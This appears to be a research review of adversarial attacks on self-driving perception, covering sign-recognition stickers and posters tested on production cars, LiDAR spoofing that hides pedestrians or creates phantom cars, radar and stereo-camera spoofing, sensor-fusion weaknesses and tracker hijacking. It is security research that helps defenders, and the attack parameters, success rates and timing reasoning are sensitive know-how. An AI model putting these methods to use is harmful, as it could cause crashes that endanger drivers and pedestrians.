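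The researchers designed each attack on two substitute models, the public detectors YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Five functions, three attacks and two substitutes make 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a researcher drove towards the altered sign three times at 8 km/h. An attack counted as successful if the car's display did not show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it. Without stickers, the cars recognised the signs on every run. The signs stood in 25,000 to 30,000 lux of sunlight, more than thirty times what the SLAP projector could add, so a projected pattern would have had little effect.

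Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed on all three runs. The other two succeeded on all three, and both hid the stop sign from C2. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks that transferred to other models.

| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Successful combinations on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
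| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

FTE had the best laboratory results, and its developers had reported that it worked on an unnamed production car, but it failed in all ten combinations tested here. RP2 had the lowest transfer rate, yet one version hid the stop sign from C2 every time. Success against research models therefore did not reliably predict which attack would work on a car.

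C2 was more vulnerable to these two attacks than the research models were, even though it comes from one of the best-selling brands in the United States. All six attempts to attack its speed limit function failed. Wang and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the stop sign function to avoid false alarms, or that the car uses an older model, but they could not inspect the system to check. They reported the weakness to the manufacturer.

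The gap between 6.67% and 51.6% is partly due to different measures. The original papers mostly counted the images in which an attack worked, while Wang and colleagues counted whether the sign appeared on the display during a drive. If a car needs only a few good images to recognise a sign, an attack can work in most images and still fail.

Three runs are also too few to rule out occasional success. An attack that worked on half of all drives would fail three times in a row one time in eight, so some of the 28 failed attacks may sometimes work. Each of the two "100%" results is also based on just three drives. The researchers point out that more runs would have taken so long that the light would have changed.

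The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This is too generous, because it includes sales of every model from all five candidate brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. Map data can't explain the failures, however, because no map could have included signs that the researchers had just put up on a car park roof. The cars must have recognised the signs with their sensors.

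### Why one good look at a sign can be enough

Wang and colleagues noticed that some cars kept a sign on the display after detecting it. To find out how long this lasted, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, took it away, and waited 20 to 60 seconds. They then drove the car past where the sign had been.

In spatial memorisation, a car stores a sign's type and location until it has passed that location, however long that takes. Ordinary tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most. Cars C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after a minute. C2 continued to show the stop sign until it had passed the sign's position, and all three cars displayed the speed limit as they passed.

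Remembering signs makes sense for driving, since a speed limit applies from the sign onwards and a truck may block the camera's view before the car gets there. It also makes hiding attacks harder and appearing attacks easier, because the car only has to detect a sign once, at any point on the approach, to remember it.

Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and a hiding attack has a 90% probability of succeeding at each. The attack has to succeed all ten times, so its overall probability of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An appearing attack with the same success rate has to succeed only once, so its probability of failing is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

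| Success at each of ten moments | Hiding attack succeeds overall | Appearing attack succeeds overall |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Almost never | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | Almost always |
| 99% | 90% | Almost always |

A hiding attack needs to work about 99% of the time at each moment to succeed on nine drives out of ten. A crude appearing attack succeeds nearly as often even if it works only 20% of the time at each moment.

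These calculations assume that the ten moments are independent, but two images taken a second apart show the same sign in almost the same light, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If all ten moments had the same outcome, both attacks would succeed 90% of the time. With partial dependence, the hiding attack would succeed between 35% and 90% of the time, and the appearing attack between 90% and almost 100%.

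### Measuring success over a whole approach

Wang and colleagues turned this reasoning into two metrics that other researchers can calculate without a production car. They divide the approach into *n* stretches of road and measure the share of images in which the attack works in each, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. The overall success rates are

SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)^(*m*/*n*) for hiding attacks

SysAA = 1 − ((1 − *f*₁) × (1 − *f*₂) × … × (1 − *f*ₙ))^(*m*/*n*) for appearing attacks

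where *m* is the number of chances the car has to memorise the sign. It equals *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which the car would normally detect the sign, *v* is its speed and *t* is the time it needs to memorise it. If the success rate is the same value *x* throughout, the formulas reduce to *x*ᵐ and 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ, the calculation in the example above.

On the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid the stop sign in an average of 56.8% of images, but the rate varied widely with distance. It was 41.8% from 0 to 5 metres, 10.0% from 5 to 10, 23.8% from 10 to 15, 65.4% from 15 to 20, 99.9% from 20 to 25 and 100% from 25 to 30. Despite the 56.8% average, SysHA is only about 2% for a car travelling at 48 km/h that needs half a second to memorise a sign (*m* = 4.5). The attack hides the sign almost completely beyond 20 metres, but the car usually detects it before reaching it.

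The researchers averaged SysHA over three speeds and over memorisation times of up to one second. They calculated it for each attack on the detector the attack was designed for (white-box) and on six other detectors (transfer).

| Hiding attack | White-box, average over images | White-box, SysHA | Transfer, average over images | Transfer, SysHA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
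| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

Two of the three attacks fall to 6.6% or less even though the attacker knows the model completely. The white-box figures for RP2 and FTE each come from a single detector on which the attack nearly failed at one distance, whereas the transfer figures average six detectors. The higher transfer figures are therefore not evidence that these attacks work better on unknown models.

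Appearing attacks look much stronger by these metrics. The appearing version of SIB scores 87.6% in the white-box test and 64.2% when transferred. In the white-box test, it worked in only about a third as many images as the hiding version, so averaging over images would have wrongly ranked the hiding version higher.

SysHA also suggests that the car park tests made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. The cars approached from about 50 metres away at 8 km/h, which takes 22 seconds. At 48 km/h, the same approach takes less than four. If the car has one chance per second to detect the object, and the attack has a 90% probability of preventing each detection, the object stays hidden for the whole approach 10% of the time at the test speed and 66% of the time at the higher speed. The tests were run at 8 km/h for safety, because that was the speed limit on the car park's roof,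 but the 6.67% they measured is not a good estimate for a car at normal speed.

Spatial memorisation does not explain all the results either:

| Function | Spatial memorisation | Successful combinations |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2, stop sign | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4, speed limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

All six attacks on C1 failed even though it did not memorise signs, and C2, the only car that any attack deceived, did memorise them. The attacks on C1 may have failed because its model made different errors from the substitute models, and the same could be true of the other cars. Wang and colleagues call memorisation one potential major factor, and evidence from five functions cannot support a stronger claim.

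The metrics do not cover attacks that make a car mistake one sign for another, like the original RP2 stickers. The result of such an attack depends on whether the car replaces an earlier detection with a later one. If it does, a pattern that makes a stop sign look like a speed limit sign has to work in the last few metres, where the camera's view is best.

### Tests on production cars in 2025 and 2026

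The main prediction from spatial memorisation is that appearing attacks should work better on production cars than hiding attacks. A test in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) supports this. Two of the researchers had also worked on the NDSS study.

The DiffSign attack uses an image generator to design a poster that a detector classifies as a traffic sign but most people don't. It optimises the generated picture as a whole instead of individual pixels, so the result looks more like street art or an advertisement than noise. In a survey of 121 people, 21% saw a stop sign in the DiffSign images, compared with 90% for a real one. Only 41% thought the images were likely to appear in daily life, so a passer-by might still find such a poster odd.

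Outdoors, DiffSign fooled research detectors in 83.3% of images on average. Its lowest success rate was 47.8%, for a fake stop sign at night. Even that rate would be enough if the car needed only one detection, because the chance of at least one detection in ten independent tries would be more than 99.8%.

Ma and colleagues then tested the posters on the sign recognition systems of two production cars from unnamed leading brands. They drove each car past a poster ten times per scenario, with the poster straight ahead or to one side. After each pass, they moved the car away and made sure the sign was no longer in its memory. A fake 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes.

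This result shows that a pattern designed on a public detector can reliably make a production car detect a sign that isn't there. It is consistent with the 6.67% in the NDSS test, which covered only hiding attacks. The evidence is limited to two cars, two kinds of sign and one sunny afternoon, and it includes no comparison with older appearing attacks on the same cars. It is therefore unclear how much of the 97% comes from DiffSign's design and how much from memorisation, which may make even a simple poster effective.

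The production cars only displayed the false signs. Ma and colleagues used a simulation to test whether a car would also stop for one. DiffSign caused an unnecessary stop in all ten trials, while older attacks that make false objects appear caused none. The simulated car recognised one of the older patterns only at short range, too late to respond. A single false detection may be enough to display a sign, but it affects the driving only if it comes early enough.

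In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the cameras of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, a second production car and five add-on driver-assistance devices to film a car with flashing emergency lights. With the lights off, a public detector called SSD found the car in the Tesla footage with a confidence of 0.98. With the lights on, its confidence fell as low as 0.03 in some images. An attacker could use such lights to hide a parked vehicle at night.

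Feldman and colleagues ran public detectors on the footage because they had no access to Tesla's detectors. Their study therefore shows that a production camera can record images that deceive a public detector, and they acknowledge that Tesla's software may behave differently. They were looking for a technical cause of 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators had named driver distraction as a primary cause of those crashes. The US road safety regulator told the researchers it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that its reward programme for reported flaws does not cover adversarial changes to the environment.

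The spatial memorisation that Wang and colleagues found applies to signs, which stay in one place. If a self-driving car kept every other vehicle in memory until it passed the spot where it had detected them, it would brake for cars that had already driven away. It has to drop vehicles from memory sooner, so hiding a vehicle may be easier than hiding a sign. Feldman and colleagues found that adding tracking did not solve the flashing-light problem.

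Other recent experiments used research models or small test vehicles. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026), an infrared display in front of a real stop sign succeeded at least 99.70% of the time against one research classifier and at least 40.69% against another. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes a car that displays changing patches to steer the car behind it towards a destination the attacker chooses. The researchers tested the attack in a simulator and on a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car. In *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026), researchers at UC Santa Cruz report 81.8% success on "driverless cars" with signs that a vision-language model reads as instructions, but they used driving photographs and a small robotic car.

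In tests on production cars, attacks that hide real signs failed in most combinations, with one function as a clear exception, but an attack that makes a false sign appear worked in nearly every pass on the two cars tested. LiDAR and stereo cameras can expose a poster of a pedestrian because it is flat, but they help less against a false sign because real signs are flat too.

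## False distances from LiDAR, radar and stereo cameras

LiDAR can expose a flat poster because it measures distance with light, but an attacker can falsify those measurements by shining light back at the scanner. Radar and stereo cameras measure distance differently, but attackers can falsify their measurements too.

### How false light adds and removes points

A typical scanner fires a laser pulse, waits for the reflection and calculates

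*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *d* is the distance to the object, *t* is the time until the reflection arrives, and *c* is the speed of light, about 0.3 metres per nanosecond (a billionth of a second). The formula divides by two because the light travels there and back. If the reflection arrives after 200 nanoseconds, the object is 0.3 × 200 / 2 = 30 metres away. The scanner repeats this in thousands of directions to build up its point cloud.

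If an attacker's pulse has the same wavelength as the real reflection, is stronger, and arrives only 100 nanoseconds after the scanner fires, the scanner records a point at 15 metres instead of 30. To choose where the point appears, the attacker has to predict when the scanner will fire, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres.

A detector recognises a car by the pattern of points on its surface, so enough false points in that pattern make the detector report a car that isn't there. In a hiding attack, false pulses replace the real reflections. They can scatter a pedestrian's points along the laser beams until no human shape remains, or move the points so close to the scanner that it discards them as unreliable.

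Material that covers the scanner or absorbs its light could also remove points. Kim and Kaur (2024) note in *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* that a scanner treats a missing return as the absence of an object. An attacker would have to reach the car to cover its sensors, and the car might detect that returns from the road surface had also disappeared.

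### From a few false points to a complete false car

In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019) tried to make the LiDAR detector in Baidu's Apollo system report an obstacle about 5 metres ahead. They used one scanner, the Velodyne VLP-16. At first they injected simple shapes such as a wall, but the detector detected none of them. The false points covered only 8 degrees horizontally, which is about 0.7 metres at that distance, less than half the width of a car.

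The researchers then searched for positions where the few false points they could create would make the detector report an obstacle. Gradually adjusting the positions worked in only 30% of cases, because the search often got stuck where no small change helped. Starting the search from many different positions raised the success rate to about 75%. In Apollo's simulator, the false obstacle made a moving car brake hard and kept another car stopped at a junction after the light turned green.

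The attack assumed white-box access to the detector and the rest of the perception system. Apollo is open source, but for a closed system an attacker would first need a copy of the model. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) presented a black-box attack that needs no such access and succeeded about 80% of the time on average. It exploits the fact that detectors learn to recognise distant or partly hidden cars from very few points. They may therefore classify an equally sparse pattern close by as a car, although a real car there would return many more points.

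The attacks in both studies worked around a limit on how many false points they could inject. A nearby car normally returns about 2,000 points, but the 2020 attack could inject only about 200. In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 into the VLP-16, across more than 80 degrees. That is enough to imitate the visible surface of a car, so the attacker no longer needs the detector to make a mistake, and a stolen copy of the model adds little to the attack.

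### What newer scanners blocked

Sato and colleagues' NDSS 2024 study covered nine scanners, three older and six newer, whereas earlier attacks had mostly used the VLP-16 alone. They reported detailed measurements for seven, and could inject a shape of their choice only on the VLP-16. This required knowing the scanner's firing pattern, which is white-box knowledge of the sensor, not the detector.

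Three features hindered attacks on the other scanners. Some scanners fire several pulses at once, so one false pulse creates several points at the same distance. Others randomly vary the time between pulses, so an attacker can't predict the next one. One newer scanner, the Hesai XT32, sends its pulses in pairs and appears to accept only returns with the right interval between them, a technique called pulse fingerprinting.

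The researchers also tested a hiding attack that doesn't require knowing the firing pattern. It sends pulses at the scanner so often that one arrives during almost every measurement. The attack removed thousands of points on most of the newer scanners but only 28 on one, because the team had no laser of the right wavelength for that one.

| Scanner feature | Success in creating a phantom car | Success in hiding a real car |
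|---|---|---|
| Random timing | Falls from 80–100% to an average of 16–34%, depending on the detector | Falls by 35% on average |
| Pulse fingerprinting | Falls by 3% on average | Falls by 63% on average |

Fingerprinting affects the two attacks so differently because it lets about 100 false points through. A detector may accept 100 points as a car, but replacing 100 points on a real car leaves most of the car visible.

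The detector's training data also affected how well it resisted phantoms. PointPillars, a widely used LiDAR detector, detected the phantom car in 100% of cases with random timing when trained on nuScenes. The average was 16% when it was trained on Waymo's public data and 10% when it was trained on Apollo's. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which helps it detect distant traffic but also makes it easier to fool with false points.

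Sato and colleagues calculated the percentages by measuring how their light affected each scanner and applying those effects to recorded street scenes. They counted a phantom as successful if the detector's box overlapped the intended position at all, which is a lenient standard. They also tried the hiding attack outdoors on five real cars, and Apollo's detector missed all five for more than ten seconds.

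### Hiding a pedestrian from a moving car

In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, presented at NDSS in 2025, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues attacked a scanner on a car driving at up to 60 km/h, from as far as 110 metres away. Earlier researchers had attacked scanners from at most 15 metres, and their fastest approaching target had moved at 5 km/h. The 2025 system stood at the roadside and tracked the scanner automatically. The researchers recorded how often a LiDAR detector missed a pedestrian standing beside the lane.

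They used the flooding attack on a Livox Horizon, which has random timing. For a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, they developed a version that concentrates its pulses when the scanner points towards the pedestrian. This version is a grey-box attack because it requires some knowledge of the scan timing. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian, and the figures for attacks are from runs at 60 km/h.

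| Distance to pedestrian | Random timing, no attack | Random timing, attack | Fingerprinting, no attack | Fingerprinting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 68% | 27% |

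With random timing and no attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time between 10 and 40 metres. Under attack, it missed them at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. The researchers give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, not counting reaction time, so a car relying on this detector alone would probably start braking too late.

The result for fingerprinting is convincing only at longer range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the "50% success" at that range is not evidence that the attack worked. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success at close range to their equipment, which sometimes failed to pick up the scanner's light. That doesn't explain why the detector was so unreliable without an attack, or why it did better under attack in the last 10 metres.

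The team managed to create phantoms while the car was moving when they used an older scanner without random timing. They injected about 1,000 points of a false wall, on average, when the car was 20 to 30 metres from it. A phantom may need only a few scans to trigger hard braking, but an attack that hides the pedestrian has to keep working for three seconds as the car approaches from 70 metres to 20 metres at 60 km/h.

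A person drove the car in the high-speed tests. In a separate test, the open-source system Autoware controlled a small experimental vehicle with an older scanner. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car at 5 km/h. It also stopped for a phantom wall when travelling at 15 km/h and did not move again until the attack ended. The collision shows that the attack can defeat a complete driving system, but Autoware found objects by grouping nearby points, without a learned detector, so the test does not show how a robotaxi's models would respond.

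*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) still considers spoofing from outside hard to sustain against moving vehicles because it needs precise aim and continuous contact. The study proposes malware inside the scanner as an alternative, so stressing this difficulty helps its case. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) calls flooding one of the most effective attacks, which also helps its case because it offers a remedy. The driving tests partly support both claims. The team kept its aim on a fast car, but only on a flat, straight road and with the scanner's height known in advance.

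False points can also mislead a car about its own position. Many systems estimate how far the car has moved by matching each scan to the previous ones. Earlier attacks often failed in cities and indoors, where scans contain many walls and other features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports much more successful attacks in these places, using false shapes that change from scan to scan. A car whose position estimate drifts can leave its lane even if it detects every object around it.

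### Copying a radar's signal

Automotive radar usually transmits a radio wave whose frequency rises steadily, then starts again. By the time an echo returns, the radar is transmitting at a higher frequency, and it uses the difference to work out the delay and therefore the distance. For example, if the frequency rises by 30 megahertz per microsecond, an echo from an object 50 metres away returns after a third of a microsecond, when the difference is 10 megahertz. A false signal that produced a difference of 4 megahertz would look like an object 20 metres away.

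The attacker's signal has to rise in frequency at the same rate as the radar's, so most earlier attacks assumed that the attacker knew the radar's settings. In *MadRadar*, Hunt, Angell and colleagues (2024) presented a black-box attack that estimates these settings from the radar's transmissions while the radar is running. Using a working prototype and real radar signals, they made false objects appear, hid real ones and shifted others to new positions. They judged the attacks mainly by the radar's detections, which a car would normally combine with those from other sensors before braking.

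### Stripes that confuse stereo cameras

A stereo camera takes two images from slightly different positions. Software finds the same point in both and measures how far it has shifted, which is called the disparity. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, distance is inversely proportional to disparity:

*z* = *f* × *b* / *s*

Here *z* is the distance, *f* the focal length in pixels, *b* the spacing between the cameras and *s* the disparity in pixels. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) describes a spacing of 0.3 metres as common in self-driving systems. With that spacing and an assumed focal length of 1,000 pixels, a disparity of 15 pixels means a distance of 1,000 × 0.3 / 15 = 20 metres.

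Now suppose the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels. The correct match is at 15 pixels, but the stripes look almost the same at 5 and 25. The software places the object at 12 metres if it chooses 25, and at 60 metres if it chooses 5.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) announces a study of this weakness by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities, due at the ACM CCS security conference in November. The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The self-driving vehicle behind it underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and learned models, so an attacker may need little knowledge of the system. Rampazzi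 says ordinary objects such as fences can cause the same error.

The announcement gives no success rates or error sizes. An earlier experiment suggests that repetition alone is not always enough. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a small patch with a simple repeated pattern barely changed the estimate, which was 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7 metres. *DepthVanish* concluded that a small patch needs more carefully structured gaps between the repeated parts, but the Florida team says a small pattern can be enough if an attacker places it well. Both could be correct if the effect depends on the pattern's surroundings and the matching software.

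### Does a second kind of sensor solve the problem?

Sensor fusion is the usual defense against false distances, because a laser aimed at the LiDAR or stripes that confuse a stereo camera should not affect a radar. How well it protects the car depends on what the system does when its sensors disagree.

Take a system that combines finished detections from a LiDAR and a camera. Suppose an attack makes the LiDAR miss a pedestrian 90% of the time, while the camera misses the same pedestrian 5% of the time. In another attack, the LiDAR reports a phantom 90% of the time, and the camera happens to report an object there 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the results are:

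| The system accepts an object if | Pedestrian missed | Phantom accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor reports it | 4.5% | 90.1% |
| Both sensors report it | 90.5% | 0.9% |

Neither rule protects against both attacks. Real systems weigh the sensors in more complex ways, but they face the same conflict. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, concludes that hiding an object from the LiDAR leads to a collision only if the LiDAR dominates the fusion. Sato and colleagues believe that the LiDAR does dominate in most Level 4 cars and cite their Autoware collision as support, but a test on one small vehicle is weak evidence about a Waymo car, which has many cameras and radars. Extra LiDAR units may help less than expected because they interfere with each other, so probably only one unit scans each area.

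An attacker can also make false LiDAR points agree with the camera. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *cyber attacks can fool lidar on autonomous vehicles* explains that a system can normally recognise false points that are far out of place in the camera's view. But a single camera measures direction much better than distance. If a real car is 30 metres away, false points at 10 metres in the same direction fall inside the camera's box for that car, so the camera appears to confirm them. This is called the frustum attack, after the cone-like region behind a box in the image. Gupta and Passerone report that Hallyburton and colleagues tested it on three LiDAR-only designs and five models that fuse camera and LiDAR data at different stages. It is a black-box attack on the detector, but placing the points precisely still requires control over the scanner.

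A shaped object can deceive both a camera and LiDAR without a laser. *Invisible for Both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that alters the surface of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone. The shape affects both how the object looks in the image and where LiDAR points land on it, so a computer can search for one shape that both models miss. The search needed white-box access to the fusion system. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across several object types and fusion methods, and 3D-printed versions also worked with real sensors. In a simulation, the car controlled by Apollo hit the object every time.

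Newer models often merge the sensors' features on a grid that shows the street from above, called a bird's-eye view. This is mid fusion, so an error in one sensor can spread unchecked. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested six camera-LiDAR models, including two versions of BEVFusion, which merges features this way. They attacked only the camera images, using patches optimised with full knowledge of each model. All six models were vulnerable. In one case, average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353, and in another, the confidence score for a target object fell from 0.728 to 0.156.

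Attacks on camera-only bird's-eye-view models do not show whether sensor fusion would have helped. Gupta and Passerone describe SABER, which places objects in the surroundings to disrupt the detection of other objects, and AdvRoad, which uses posters on the road surface to make the model detect objects that are not there. A LiDAR would show that an AdvRoad poster is flat, but the BEVFusion results suggest that this may not stop the attack if the model has learned to rely on its cameras.

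## From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

A stop sign attack makes a car run the sign only if the detector misses the sign for long enough, at the wrong moment, and nothing else makes the car brake. An attack that fools the detector in most images may therefore not change how the car drives, while a few well-timed errors can cause a crash.

### How long a miss has to last

The tracker reduces the effect of brief detection errors. When the detector loses an object, the tracker keeps estimating the object's position from its last known speed, and drops the object only after a set number of images without a detection. It also blends each new detection with the position it expected. If the new detection counts for 20% of the estimate, a box that is wrong by one metre in a single image shifts a pedestrian's estimated position by only 20 centimetres. The prediction stage uses this smoothed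 track, so one bad image barely changes the forecast. The planner may also have another reason to brake, such as a stop sign on its map or a car waiting at the junction.

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, and takes 20 images a second. Its tracker accepts an object after four consecutive detections and deletes it after six consecutive misses. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) give these tracker settings for Baidu's Apollo system in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* They also give 3.4 m/s² as a safe braking rate and 6 m/s² as the maximum. The stopping distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* the braking rate, so the car needs 28 metres to stop at the safe rate and 16 metres at the maximum.

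The detector finds the sign at 50 metres and loses it at 40. If the detector misses the sign for more than 0.3 seconds, the tracker deletes it and later needs 0.2 seconds to accept it again.

| Length of the miss | Sign back in the system at | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | Never lost | Brakes gently from 28 m |
| 1 s | 23 m | Brakes at 4.1 m/s² and stops in time |
| 1.5 s | 16 m | Brakes almost as hard as it can and just stops |
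| 2 s | 9 m | Crosses the line at about 32 km/h |

When a miss begins matters as much as how long it lasts. If the two-second miss began at 50 metres, the car would have 19 metres left, enough to stop.

Wang and colleagues also tested a tracker that keeps an object for 40 images after its last detection. This would cover a gap in detection of just under two seconds, but it would keep a phantom object for just as long. Spatial memorisation, which some production cars use for signs, covers a gap of any length.

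### Stop sign attacks on a complete driving system

Ningfei Wang, who later led the production-car tests described earlier, wanted to know whether published sign attacks cause traffic violations. Wang and colleagues filmed printed stop signs at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector missed them in nine stretches of road. In a simulator, they then deleted the sign from the detector's output at the same rates. The rest of the system included a standard tracker, a planner from Apollo and a speed controller from openpilot. They ran each attack at 25, 30 and 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), ten times per speed.

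None of the five combinations of attack and detector made the car run the stop sign, although one had a 71.2% success rate against the detector alone. The attacks were weak at the distances where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph, for example, the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector YOLOv3 still found the sign in 90.4% of images under the SIB attack, so the tracker never lost it.

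The 71.2% also overstates what that attack did. It is an average for RP2 on YOLOv2 that includes almost complete success beyond 20 metres, where YOLOv2 didn't find even a clean sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, YOLOv2 found the sign slightly more often with the stickers than without. The stickers reduced detection only in the last 10 metres, where even a car travelling at 25 mph is already too close to stop.

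On the other hand, the simulation may underestimate the effect of the attacks because it deletes detections at random, independently in each image. If the detector misses 60% of images this way, the chance that it misses any given six in a row is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. On a real road, misses tend to cluster, which makes such runs more likely.

The result also depends on the car's settings. When the researchers tried other tracker settings and braking rates at 35 mph, the FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average, all of them with gentle braking.

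Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks using a method they call SysAdv. One of its two changes is to optimise the pattern only for distances between the car's shortest stopping distance and the farthest distance at which the detector can find the sign. Hiding the sign within the stopping distance achieves nothing, because the car can no longer stop in time.

SysAdv also weights each apparent size of the sign by how often the camera records it, whereas earlier attacks gave every size equal weight. A sign of height *L* at distance *D* appears *s* = *fL*/*D* pixels high, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of images in which the sign is about *s* pixels high is proportional to 1/*s*². The camera therefore records the sign at about 40 pixels high four times as often as at about 80.

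| Attack and detector | Speed | Violations, original attack | Violations, SysAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

Success against the detector alone rose much less. For FTE on YOLOv5, it rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while violations at 35 mph went from no runs to every run. An attacker who knows roughly how the car brakes can therefore cause many more violations with a modest improvement in the pattern.

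The original attacks failed only on stop signs. In the same study, an older pattern printed on a T-shirt to hide a pedestrian caused collisions in 47% of simulated runs, and the redesign raised this to 82%.

### Attacks on tracking, prediction and planning

Few studies have shown an attack on the later stages causing a failure of the whole car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues found 21 system-level attacks published between January 2017 and January 2024. Thirteen targeted perception and seven targeted end-to-end models. Only one targeted prediction and planning, a backdoor in a controller for congested traffic, and none targeted localisation or control. The count leaves out studies that measured a model's errors without running the driving system, so it undercounts research on prediction.

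*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, covers attacks on trajectory prediction and planning, including attacks that corrupt the map data a predictor relies on. But *AD²* (2026) still describes "very limited investigation" of attacks on end-to-end systems in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what it sees next.

In 2020, Yunhan Jia and colleagues demonstrated tracker hijacking, an attack that exploits the tracker's memory. It removes the box around a vehicle ahead and adds a false box slightly to one side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the same vehicle. The tracker then calculates that the vehicle is moving sideways. When the real box returns, it is too far from the expected position to match, so the tracker treats it as a new object while the old track drifts out of the lane. On recorded driving videos, the attack succeeded almost every time while altering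 an average of three images. Attacks that only hid the vehicle succeeded in at most 25% of cases.

With the tracker settings in the stop sign example, the car would track the real vehicle again after 0.2 seconds. A false track that drifts into the car's lane can last up to two seconds if the tracker keeps undetected objects for 40 images. Tracker hijacking may therefore be better at causing needless braking than at hiding a vehicle.

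Two attacks in the taxonomy of Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues also affect tracking. SlowTrack creates so many false boxes that the perception system slows down, and it caused crashes with a success rate of 95%. At 50 km/h, a car travels another 14 metres for every second of delay. Jha and colleagues used malware to alter the outputs of detection, tracking and sensor fusion, for example to make a vehicle in the next lane appear to be moving into the car's own lane. Unlike attacks that use a printed pattern, this one requires access to the car's software.

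An attacker can mislead a self-driving car's trajectory prediction by the way they drive near it. If the attacker's vehicle drifts slightly towards the lane line, it may look as if it is about to change lanes, and the self-driving car may brake for a lane change that never happens. Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues (2022) searched for small changes to a vehicle's path that would make the forecast as wrong as possible. These changes raised the prediction error by more than 150% in tests on three models and three datasets, and case studies showed that such errors could lead to unsafe driving decisions. The attack leaves no sticker behind as evidence, but the attacker has to follow a calculated path accurately in real traffic.

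In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that look harmless but make a planner crash the car. They tested two planners in the CARLA driving simulator, using only the planners' outputs. Their method starts by hiding one vehicle for the whole drive. If this causes a collision, the method shortens the time the vehicle is hidden until the collision only just happens. It then restores detections at random, adds small errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that improves the perception score while still causing a collision.

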